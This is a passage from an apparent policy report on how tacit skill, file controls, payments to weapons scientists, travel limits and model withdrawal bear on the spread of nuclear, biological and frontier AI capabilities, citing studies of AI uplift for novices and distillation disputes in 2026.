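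Many of these witnesses opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and saying that the work could not be done from books helped their case for more tests. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement mattered, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who had good reason to emphasise what their programs could do.

### Copying a bomb that already worked

That suspicion applies less to the histories of later bomb programmes. The dates below come from MacKenzie, and the durations are calculated from them.

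| Country | Start | First test | Years | Contact with earlier designers | Began by copying an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None to contact | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No sign of it |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | No | No |

Having the documents did not make the Soviet Union much faster than the United States at building a plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, had supplied a detailed diagram and description of the American design. Soviet scientists decided to copy it, with Stalin's full backing, but still had to repeat most of the American calculations and experiments. When their leader, Yuli Khariton, requested 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times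 that number.

Britain had the people as well as the information, because some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. In 1944 it planned a research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. Even then, the British bomb differed from the one Britain had set out to copy.

Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design and still needed several years to make it work. Dennis adds that, if press reports are right, China also supplied enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs, and that the gift hardly sped up Pakistan's own programme.

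These comparisons have a serious weakness, which MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. All these countries also had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium, usually with fewer resources than the United States. Nobody knows how long the design work would have taken a country that had the material from the start.

The Livermore laboratory in California comes closest to a test of whether material and documents can make up for inexperience. It opened in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos, with access to the same national stock of material and to Los Alamos's documents, but few of its staff had designed a bomb. Its first two tests failed, and one was so weak that it left the test tower standing. But inexperience was only part of the reason, because Livermore had chosen to try an unusual design.

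Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had bought advanced machines from Western companies, collected the published science and obtained useful computer programs. Inspectors who later dismantled the programme found that its main weakness was a shortage of skilled people. That shortage was not the only cause of delay, because an Israeli air raid had destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981.

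### Can a country forget the bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented, contrary to what most people assume, because the designers' skill can be lost even though the textbook physics cannot. If all design work stopped for, say, two generations, the last experienced designers would die without successors. People could still build bombs afterwards, but they would have to reinvent much of the work, even with complete archives.

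The paper gives three reasons not to push this argument too far. Later designers would know that a bomb is possible, which the first ones did not. They could learn some of the skills by working in civil nuclear power or on conventional weapons. And all the well-documented programmes aimed at a sophisticated arsenal, so a group content with one crude bomb might need much less skill. The paper therefore claims only that a disarmed world would get more warning of a new bomb programme, and that inspectors would have more time to catch it.

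American experience since then offers some support. When the United States refurbished its W76 warhead in the 2000s, it needed more of a secret material called Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. GAO reported in 2009 that the government had kept few records of the process and almost all the staff who knew it had left. Los Alamos later explained that the new material had fallen short because modern cleaning removed an impurity the old process had depended on. The original workers could not have written this down, because they had not known the impurity mattered. The United States did recover the process, after delays and considerable extra cost.

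Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, has criticised the idea that skill simply decays once tests stop. In *Repairing Credibility* (2012), Sims and Christopher Henke describe how the American laboratories reorganised their work after the last US nuclear test in 1992. The laboratories had based their authority on designers who had seen their own devices explode, but came to base it on simulations, smaller experiments and inspections of ageing warheads. An institution that keeps its staff and budget can apparently replace one kind of skill with another, so a test ban alone would be unlikely to eliminate the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons.

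In a secret experiment in the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts. The laboratory considered their design credible. But they worked only on paper, and most of the difficulties in historical weapons programmes came when engineers had to make the parts.

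*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of skill as one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, along with its materials, its institutions and what people think the weapons are for. This is more realistic than waiting for the skills to disappear as designers die. It also means that a country that kept the institutions could reverse the process fairly quickly.

### Skill in biological weapons programmes

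Controls on material are weaker in biology because germs, unlike uranium, multiply, so skill matters more. Two scholars have argued that skill has been a substantial obstacle there too.

In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel examined several experiments that had alarmed security officials. In 2002, for example, scientists in New York announced that they had made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, and many commentators concluded that anyone could do the same. Vogel interviewed the people involved and found that the work had depended on one laboratory's long experience and on craft skill few people had.

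Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley examined whole weapons programmes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). The Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan received experienced staff and instructions for an anthrax weapon the military had already developed, but still needed years to reproduce it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames management as much as science. Secrecy rules kept Soviet specialists from talking to each other and so from passing on their skills.

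Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that this research treats skills of very different difficulty as if they were the same. They work with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks from AI, and draw on their team's laboratory experience. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor, or in weeks alone, but diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills, so inexperience offers little protection.

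Both sides could be right, because they consider different attackers. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied states that wanted reliable weapons in large quantities, while Jia and colleagues worry about one person who would settle for much less. MacKenzie and Spinardi make essentially the same point when they express doubt about crude nuclear bombs.

### Slow to spread, impossible to seize

Skill spreads slowly, which greatly helps anyone trying to control a dangerous capability. Dennis calls a lack of skill a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, because a determined state will eventually acquire the capability but will fail more often and spend more along the way. The delay gives other governments time for diplomacy or sanctions.

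Skill is almost impossible to remove. After the 1991 war, inspectors in Iraq could destroy equipment and take away nuclear material, but the engineers kept their knowledge. Interviews may not reveal how skilled an engineer is. Outsiders can only try to influence the people themselves, by offering them other work or restricting what they do.

Equipment can also replace skill, so the need for skill can become a weaker barrier even if nobody steals anything. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a now routine method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Manufacturers later built most of that skill into a machine, which users need only learn to operate.

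### The Tinner files

Files have the opposite weakness, as Switzerland found when it tried to destroy some. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, acquired uranium-enrichment technology while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s and later ran a network that sold equipment and designs to Libya, Iran and North Korea. When Libya gave up its weapons programme, it handed over a set of bomb drawings on paper, which American officials took away.

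Three of the network's engineers, Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, were Swiss. Swiss investigators who searched their computers found digital bomb designs among a huge number of other files. In November 2007 the Swiss government ordered the files destroyed. President Pascal Couchepin announced the destruction in May 2008, saying the designs must not fall into the wrong hands. The IAEA had supervised it.

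Critics in Switzerland objected that the government had destroyed evidence in a criminal case. Some suspected it had acted to please Washington, because the Tinners had secretly helped the CIA against Khan. In 2009 officials announced that copies of some of the files had turned up in the federal prosecutors' archive. The government then had to decide again which pages to destroy.

The officials had every reason to search their own offices thoroughly, and they still missed a set. They also had no power over copies abroad. The New York Times reported in 2008 that investigators had found designs on the network's computers in several countries. Destroying the Swiss files removed a risk of theft or leaks from the court case, but Swiss officials were at least guarding those copies.

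Building a bomb takes much more than a design. Khan reportedly promised Libya everything it needed to make nuclear weapons, but Dennis asks who in Libya could have used it. Libya's lack of skill probably did more to prevent a bomb than the destruction of the files.

### Encryption: a munition that anyone could copy

The United States made a much larger attempt to control files in the 1990s. To help American intelligence read foreign messages, US law treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it.

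In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and it soon reached other countries over the internet. The authorities investigated Zimmermann for about three years, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charges. By then, MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book. The export rules did not cover books, so anyone could legally mail the book to Europe. Volunteers there later scanned a printed copy of a newer version and turned it back into working software.

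American companies could usually export encryption only if it was weak, which typically meant 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found one such key in eight days by trying possible values in the spare time of about 120 computers. The stronger encryption sold inside the United States used 128-bit keys, and trying every possible value would take 2⁸⁸ times as long. Foreign buyers wanted the stronger encryption too, and could get equally strong encryption from companies outside the United States. In January 2000 the American government dropped most of the restrictions.

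The export controls did keep weak encryption in ordinary products for years, which presumably made eavesdropping easier. But people who wanted strong encryption could download it, so the controls mostly affected those who were not trying to hide. They also left a security problem behind. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, which let attackers break connections that should have been safe.

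Mathematicians around the world already understood strong encryption, and a competent programmer could write it from published papers. But no one can write out the weights of a leading model from a paper, so a control on weights could work as long as the developer keeps them secret. After a leak, it would fail in much the same way as the control on PGP.

### What leaks from an AI laboratory

Stolen weights are more dangerous than a stolen bomb design in one respect, because they are a finished product. Turning a bomb design into a weapon takes material, factories and years of practice, which slowed Pakistan and Libya. Someone who steals weights avoids most of these obstacles and needs only chips and fairly ordinary engineering skill to run them.

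That friction does exist in training new models. Engineers have to judge which promising ideas will still work in a much larger model, and a wrong guess can waste months of computing. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people do research that matters to the most advanced models. That is few for the software industry, but far more than the 50 or so bomb designers.

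Researchers' methods are much harder to contain than their judgement. Researchers publish papers, change jobs and talk to friends at other companies. Someone who has seen a method work also knows it is worth trying, which was a large part of what other countries learned from the first atomic bombs.

Watching for large computers would catch only some of this research. Scher cites an analysis that found about half of the new methods in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that needed less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Eight H100s fit in one server, and Scher knows of no way to find every installation of that size. Testing whether a method works at full scale takes far more chips, which inspectors are more likely to notice.

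Capabilities can also leak through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This doesn't require a thief inside the company. Suppose a developer collects a million answers of 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). Those billion tokens would take up roughly 4 gigabytes as text, compared with about 1,000 gigabytes for the weights of a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. If the developer spreads its questions over 1,000 accounts, each account sends only 1,000, which is hard to tell from normal business use.

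The new model learns to imitate the answers it has seen from the stronger model, but it is not a copy of that model. Its developer still needs chips, a reasonably capable model to start from and people who know how to train it.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. Distillation is common in the industry and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026).

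Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers called it one factor among several. Neither side is neutral, since the official's claim supports tighter controls and the other two may want to protect the companies' reputation. The second account fits better with how distillation works, because a company with poor engineers could do little with another model's answers.

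### Can AI replace an apprenticeship?

If AI systems can teach or replace tacit skill, they will reduce the main obstacle that slowed earlier weapons programmes. By early 2025, models did well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It was not yet clear whether a beginner could use such answers to do practical work.

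*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run by the non-profit Active Site, of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. The trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience; earlier public trials in real laboratories had involved at most ten. Participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the usual safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

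Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Too few people finished to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample. It also got further through almost every stage of the work. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

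Participants who had AI thought it was less helpful at the end of the trial than near the start, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because videos show hand movements.

A study published the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found that AI helped much more with work done entirely at a computer. It gave 57 novices written questions or programming tasks in biology. On one difficult virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, while experts had averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The novices therefore missed much of what the models could do, even with no laboratory work involved.

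*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) challenges the view that AI supplies explicit knowledge and that hands-on skill remains a barrier. The paper, from SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, re-examines the AI group's chat records and laboratory notebooks from the Active Site trial. For one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, of whom 12 succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage was as high as 41%, not 21%. Many of the others failed because they had the wrong plan, often after bad advice from the AI.

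The 41% is an upper estimate, as Rodriguez and colleagues recognise, because those with a bad plan might also have made practical mistakes. People who found a workable plan may also have been more able in general. But bad advice is a much less lasting obstacle than poor practical skills. The team found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they give better answers to badly worded questions. No comparable trial has yet tested these newer models with novices in a laboratory, so the result applies to models from mid-2025 and probably understates what current ones can do.

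Automation may matter more than better advice because it removes some of the practical work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and run the equipment. Like the PCR machine, it lets users rely on skill that others have built in. People still had to build the laboratory, keep it supplied and deal with some breakdowns. The demonstrations covered only work with DNA and similar molecules, and did not test whether a novice could do anything dangerous. Such a laboratory is also large, expensive and easy to count, so inspectors can find some of the skill once it is built into equipment.

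AI research has no such physical stage apart from the chips. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement to restrict it takes effect. A model's weights would then contain the judgement that now takes engineers years to acquire, and anyone who stole the weights would also get that judgement.

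## Employing, hiring away or restricting the people who know

A government can't confiscate an expert's skills, so if it worries about how they might be used, it has to influence the expert. It can pay for harmless work in the expert's own country, bring the expert to its country, or limit where the expert may travel and work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States mostly paid weapons scientists to stay and work in their own countries. It had no authority over Russian citizens, and it could hardly have taken in tens of thousands of them and their families.

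### The science centres in Moscow and Kyiv

In the mid-1990s a mid-level Russian researcher earned about $100 a month, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Foreign governments could therefore outbid the Russian state for very little money. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, and a year later the United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine agreed on a similar centre in Kyiv. Both offered weapons scientists grants for peaceful research.

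GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) describes how a team got a grant. The scientists sent a proposal through their institute to their own government, which had to approve the project and certify that the senior members had weapons expertise. The centre then passed the proposal to the funders, who each chose which projects to fund. In Washington, officials and outside scientists reviewed about 1,000 proposals a year. They generally rejected teams in which fewer than half the scientists were senior weapons experts. They also checked for military uses, and turned down a proposal for a rocket to launch several satellites at once because it could have carried several warheads. For a board meeting in March 2001, they reviewed 148 proposals and found that 92 met the criteria, but they had money for only 31.

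Successful applicants filled in timesheets, and the centre paid them through their personal bank accounts so the money did not pass through their directors. A senior scientist received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average wage was about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. By March 2001 the funders had provided $328.5 million for projects, nearly half of it from the United States. About 21,000 senior scientists had taken part, out of an estimated 30,000 to 75,000 in the former Soviet Union. The funding averaged about $15,600 per senior scientist who took part, including equipment and assistants' pay.

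Most of them worked part-time. The table shows GAO's figures for US-funded projects in 2000, with earnings calculated at $22 a day.

| Days worked in the year | Senior scientists | Share | Most they could earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 3,156 | 48% | $1,100 |
| 51–100 | 1,773 | 27% | $2,200 |
| 101–150 | 961 | 15% | $3,300 |
| 151–200 | 447 | 7% | $4,400 |
| More than 200 | 207 | 3% | $4,840 (for the maximum of 220 days) |

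Fifty days of grant work paid about as much as an average Russian earned in a year, so even a small grant was a good reason to stay. But the work left most of the year free, and the agreements allowed grant holders to spend that time on Russian nuclear weapons. Auditors had no right to find out what else they did. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian Ministry of Defence never submitted a proposal, so the programme did not reach their scientists.

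By April 2011 Russia was pulling out of the Moscow centre, after the United States and other donors had spent $1 billion (The Moscow Times, 2011). A critic quoted by Lincoln Daily News (2011) said that propping up weapons institutes had probably undone whatever good the grants did. Adriaan van der Meer, the centre's director, credited it with creating a civilian research community almost from scratch. Both may be right, since the centre's main purpose was to keep skills from reaching hostile states, and weapons institutes that could pay their staff served that purpose too.

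### Ball and Gerber's survey

The best evidence that the grants changed anyone's mind comes from a survey in Ball and Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About a fifth of the Russian scientists surveyed said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq.

The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, an account of a lecture by Ball, gives more detail. The survey covered just over 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12% had applied and failed, and 38% had never applied. Among grant holders, 12% were willing to work in one of the four countries, compared with 25% of the others. (Those two rates average 18.5%, while Ball gave 21% for the whole sample, so the figures probably come from slightly different calculations.)

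With about 300 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 6 percentage points either way, so the 13-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The true margin is somewhat wider because scientists at the same institute share their circumstances.

The grants may not have caused the gap. Western reviewers picked the stronger proposals, and good scientists with foreign contacts had better prospects anyway. A fairer test would compare grant holders with the 70 or so people who applied and failed, but the lecture's figures combine them with people who never applied. Russian grants made no difference to willingness, which suggests that money was not the whole explanation. Working with Western colleagues may have changed people's attitudes, or Western grants may have gone to people who already liked the West.

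The survey also included few if any nuclear warhead designers, the most important group, because Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes. The US State Department's science centre programme paid for the research, so grant holders had some reason to give the answer the funder hoped for. And someone who says they would "consider" a job in North Korea may be far from ready to move there.

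### Who was on the payroll

The US Department of Energy ran a separate programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which paired weapons institutes with American companies. By 2007 the department claimed to have supported more than 16,770 scientists. GAO checked the payment records of 97 projects and found that 3,472 of the 6,453 people paid (54%) had claimed no weapons experience. They received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million in payments. GAO also found that 972 participants were born in 1970 or later, so the oldest were about 21 when the Soviet Union collapsed. In one project the department approved a team of 27, but 152 people ended up on the payroll.

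Some of these people may have had weapons experience that they did not declare. Three officials from American national laboratories told the auditors that Russian law forbade asking about it. But when the auditors visited one institute that was supposedly employing former biological weapons scientists, the project leader said the institute had never done weapons work, and the department cancelled the project.

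Managers at 10 of the 22 institutes that GAO interviewed said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. It gave some weapons institutes a new generation of staff, which was nearly the opposite of what Congress wanted.

The longer-term aim was to move people into permanent civilian jobs. The department claimed 2,790 of these, including 350 at a Russian institute whose managers could account for no more than 160, most of them part-time. In the Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise*, the political scientist Sharon Weiner explains that creating jobs was difficult, so officials instead reported how many scientists they had "engaged". That number ran into the tens of thousands, while the jobs never exceeded a few thousand. Some of the jobs were unattractive, and one Russian scientist compared them to asking the bomb designers at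 Los Alamos to make baby diapers.

### The exodus that never came

Very few Soviet weapons scientists seem to have gone to work for hostile states. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that few had sold secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. About 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, according to a Pentagon estimate cited in *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology), but nobody knew how many had gone to countries of concern.

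A shortage of buyers may explain this better than the grants do. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the Obolensk biological laboratory, recalled offering his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992, when he was desperate for work. He reportedly got no reply. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) found that countries with successful nuclear programmes almost never recruited foreigners for important work. They sent their own people abroad to train, often in civilian nuclear power, then brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States.

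While the West was paying Russian scientists to stay, Russia was training Iranians, and by 2003 it had taught hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites. Parrish and Robinson (2000) called such training "brain drain through training" and noted that in July 1998 Russia had closed a course for Iranian students in St Petersburg on national security grounds. The science centres could not prevent this training, because a Russian scientist could teach Iranians without leaving Russia.

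The number of emigrants is a poor measure of the danger. The National Academies warned that one or two people like the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs could do damage. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that a foreign detonation expert who had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, officially on making industrial diamonds.

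### What would show that the grants worked

If hardly anyone left, either the grants worked or hardly anyone would have left without them. A lottery could have helped to show which. In March 2001, 92 proposals met the American criteria, but 61 of them got no American money. The centres could have drawn lots among all 92 and followed the funded and unfunded applicants for several years.

Even that might not have been enough. Suppose one scientist in 1,000 would go to a hostile state without a grant, and a grant halves that risk. Among 21,000 scientists with grants, 10 or 11 would go, compared with 21 in a group of the same size without grants. That difference would be hard to distinguish from chance, even if investigators could trace all 42,000 people.

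More common events would be easier to study. Security services might know how often foreign recruiters approached scientists, and whether scientists with grants were more likely to refuse. Employment records could show whether grant holders had left weapons work five years later. The centres' agreements gave auditors no right to collect this information.

The survey makes it plausible that Western grants reduced the temptation, but the audits show that much of the Energy Department programme's money went to people who posed little risk. The argument for paying therefore depends mostly on the low price. At $15,600 a scientist, preventing even one serious transfer of expertise might have justified the whole programme, though nobody can identify one that it prevented.

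### Iraq and Libya

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American-led administration disbanded the organisations that had employed Iraq's weapons experts and banned many senior ones from government jobs. The State Department then opened a science centre in Baghdad to find them other work. Peter Smallwood, the centre's first executive director, writes with William Liimatainen in *Securing WMD Expertise* that the programme began with $2 million but never received the further $57.5 million or more it expected from American and Iraqi funds.

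More than 120 experts joined and received a stipend. Government ministries hired about two dozen, universities took a few, and most remained unemployed. Insurgents threatened some experts and killed others for working with Americans. Still, in January 2005 a State Department spokesman announced that the programme had successfully employed some 120 scientists in other fields, according to United Press International's *120 Iraqi scientists no more make weapons* (2005). He was apparently counting everyone who received a stipend.

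The Christian Science Monitor's *A $20 million carrot to keep WMD scientists in Iraq* reported that key scientists had already gone to Syria and Sudan, and that the former head of the long-range missile programme had reportedly fled to Iran. Smallwood and Liimatainen recommend keeping a reserve of money and trained staff for the next collapse, because scientists with families to feed cannot wait two years for Congress to approve a budget.

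Libya's government kept paying its former weapons scientists after it gave up its programmes, so an American effort that began in 2004 concentrated on converting their workplaces to civilian research, such as desalination. GAO found that by May 2007 the Department of Energy had spent about $934,000 on this, of which $910,000 (97%) stayed at American laboratories. The work stopped during Libya's civil war. Afterwards the United States asked the interim government to help it contact the scientists again, according to Fox News' *U.S. officials program aims to prevent Libyan scientists and terror groups ties*.

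### Bringing the experts home

Hiring an enemy's experts is an older practice. Under Operation Paperclip, which began in 1945, the United States brought in about 1,600 German scientists, engineers and technicians, both to use their skills and to keep them from the Soviet Union. One of them, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, had led development of the V-2 missile and later directed the design of the rocket that took Americans to the moon.

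The programme involved moral compromises. President Truman had excluded active Nazis, but officials rewrote some files to get people in. One of the engineers, Arthur Rudolph, had managed production at an underground V-2 factory that used slave labour. He gave up his American citizenship in the 1980s to avoid a trial over his role there. Paperclip also failed to keep German skills out of Soviet hands. In October 1946 Soviet troops rounded up more than 2,000 German specialists in a single operation and sent them east with their families.

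Later American offers were smaller and voluntary. A 1992 law set aside up to 750 immigrant visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union. *US hopes to lure Iraqi scientists* (Agres, 2003) reports that the US Senate passed a bill in March 2003 to admit up to 500 Iraqi weapons scientists and their families in return for information. Moving experts abroad puts them further from hostile recruiters than a grant does. But it also takes capable people from a country that may badly need them, and adds to the hiring country's weapons expertise.

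### Can a public programme afford AI researchers?

The science centres could afford their scientists because nobody else wanted to pay them. But AI companies compete fiercely for leading researchers. In 2025 The New York Times reported that Meta had hired a 24-year-old for about $250 million over four years. That sum is three-quarters of what the science centres spent on projects for 21,000 senior scientists up to March 2001. Most US civil servants, by comparison, cannot earn more than about $200,000 a year.

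Such packages are rare, and a public programme would not need to match them. It could look for people with few good job offers, such as the staff of a bankrupt laboratory or good engineers in a country where AI companies pay badly. It might also offer a visa or time on large computers, which many researchers cannot get on their own. But the Energy Department's experience suggests that managers would soon count anyone who could plausibly call themselves an AI researcher. A generous programme might also attract people to the dangerous specialities it was paying others to leave.

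Companies can hire away a whole team much faster than a government can. In March 2024 Microsoft took on most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection kept its name and its models but largely stopped competing at the frontier. The same approach could work against a careless laboratory if its staff were willing to move, but the laboratory would keep its model weights and have fewer people to look after them.

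### China's travel limits

China has restricted its AI experts' travel. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, which carried the report, says the authorities choose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists and executives of state companies. By September it had extended the travel limits to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, so it is unclear how many people the limits cover.

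Separate rules that took effect on 15 September let China's government stop citizens from leaving if they break its technology export rules or endanger "industrial or technological security". People who do something illegal abroad can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), warned that officials could define such offences vaguely and change the definitions easily.

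Travel limits probably make it harder for a foreign company to hire away a senior researcher. They do little to stop knowledge from spreading through papers, calls or open-weight models. They may also drive away the people they are meant to keep, because ambitious students who expect to need permission to travel once they are senior have a good reason to leave early in their careers.

### Engineers who change employers

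The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips, and it has never been allowed to sell one to China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype. China had offered experts signing bonuses of up to about $700,000, and some recruits worked under false names. The prototype produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

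Many of the most likely recruits were Chinese-born engineers who had learned the work abroad, which fits Carrigan's pattern of countries relying on their own citizens with foreign training. Export controls had kept the machine out of China, but the people who knew how it worked could retire and move there. ASML's staff sign confidentiality agreements, but these are hard to enforce in China, and European privacy law limits the company's ability to track former employees.

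Governments and companies can slow such moves. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and permanent residents from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence, and Chinese chip companies soon lost American staff. Employers can use non-compete agreements, which stop people from joining a rival for a set time. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind kept some departing staff in Britain on full pay for up to a year if they agreed not to work for a competitor. California, where most leading American AI laboratories are based, does not enforce such agreements.

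A paid year off suits AI better than bomb design, because details of a training method can be out of date within a year, whereas a warhead designer's knowledge stays dangerous for decades. A paid year off also burdens the departing employee less than a travel ban does. If 100 people who each earn $1 million leave a company in a year, the company pays $100 million, which a leading laboratory could afford. However, an engineer's general judgement about what works in large models will last much longer than a year.

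### The price of restrictions

International human rights law gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. Governments may limit this right for national security, but only as far as necessary. A short delay for someone who has just handled secret weights is much easier to defend than an open-ended permit system, and restricting travel by a researcher's children is harder still to justify. Most of the Russian scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey approved of controls on weapons researchers working abroad. But they were judging a narrow group whose work was clearly military, and AI researchers mostly don't do work of that kind.

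Restrictions can also suppress useful warnings. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry. A rule meant to protect training secrets should therefore leave people free to report dangers to a regulator.

Restrictions usually harm migrants most. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department looked for economic spies under its China Initiative, and several cases against academics collapsed. In a survey of about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent, Yu Xie and colleagues found in 2023 that around three-fifths had thought about leaving the country. Such suspicion could push skilled people towards the government that the investigators are worried about.

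Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the American authorities accused him of being a communist, then kept him in the country for five years, partly so that what he knew would go out of date. They let him go to China in 1955, and he later led its missile programme.

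## Withdrawing a model its developer still hosts

A hosted model is one of the few AI capabilities that someone can take back quickly. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the weights never leave the developer's servers, so users lose the model when those servers stop responding. Nobody has to find or retrieve copies, but users keep the answers they already have, including any they collected for distillation.

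A provider can withdraw a model at four levels, and 2026 supplied an example of each:

- One customer. Anthropic revoked a global telecom company's access to its Mythos model, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The White House had complained that the customer had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party.
- One country. Anthropic prohibits the use of its products from within China, as a spokesperson confirmed in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).
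- A class of customers. From 26 June only organisations on a government list, and their staff, could use Mythos 5.
- Everyone. On 12 June Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers.

The provider needs different information for each level. Closing an account requires only identifying the account. Shutting out a country requires working out where users are, usually from internet addresses and payment details that a determined user can disguise. Shutting out foreign nationals requires checking people's identities. Shutting out everyone requires no information about users, so a provider that cannot tell its customers apart may have to do that even when a government objects to only some of them.

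### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. With few safeguards, it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work.

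A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out compulsory licensing. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to a person close to Anthropic, the government had tested Fable and approved its release.

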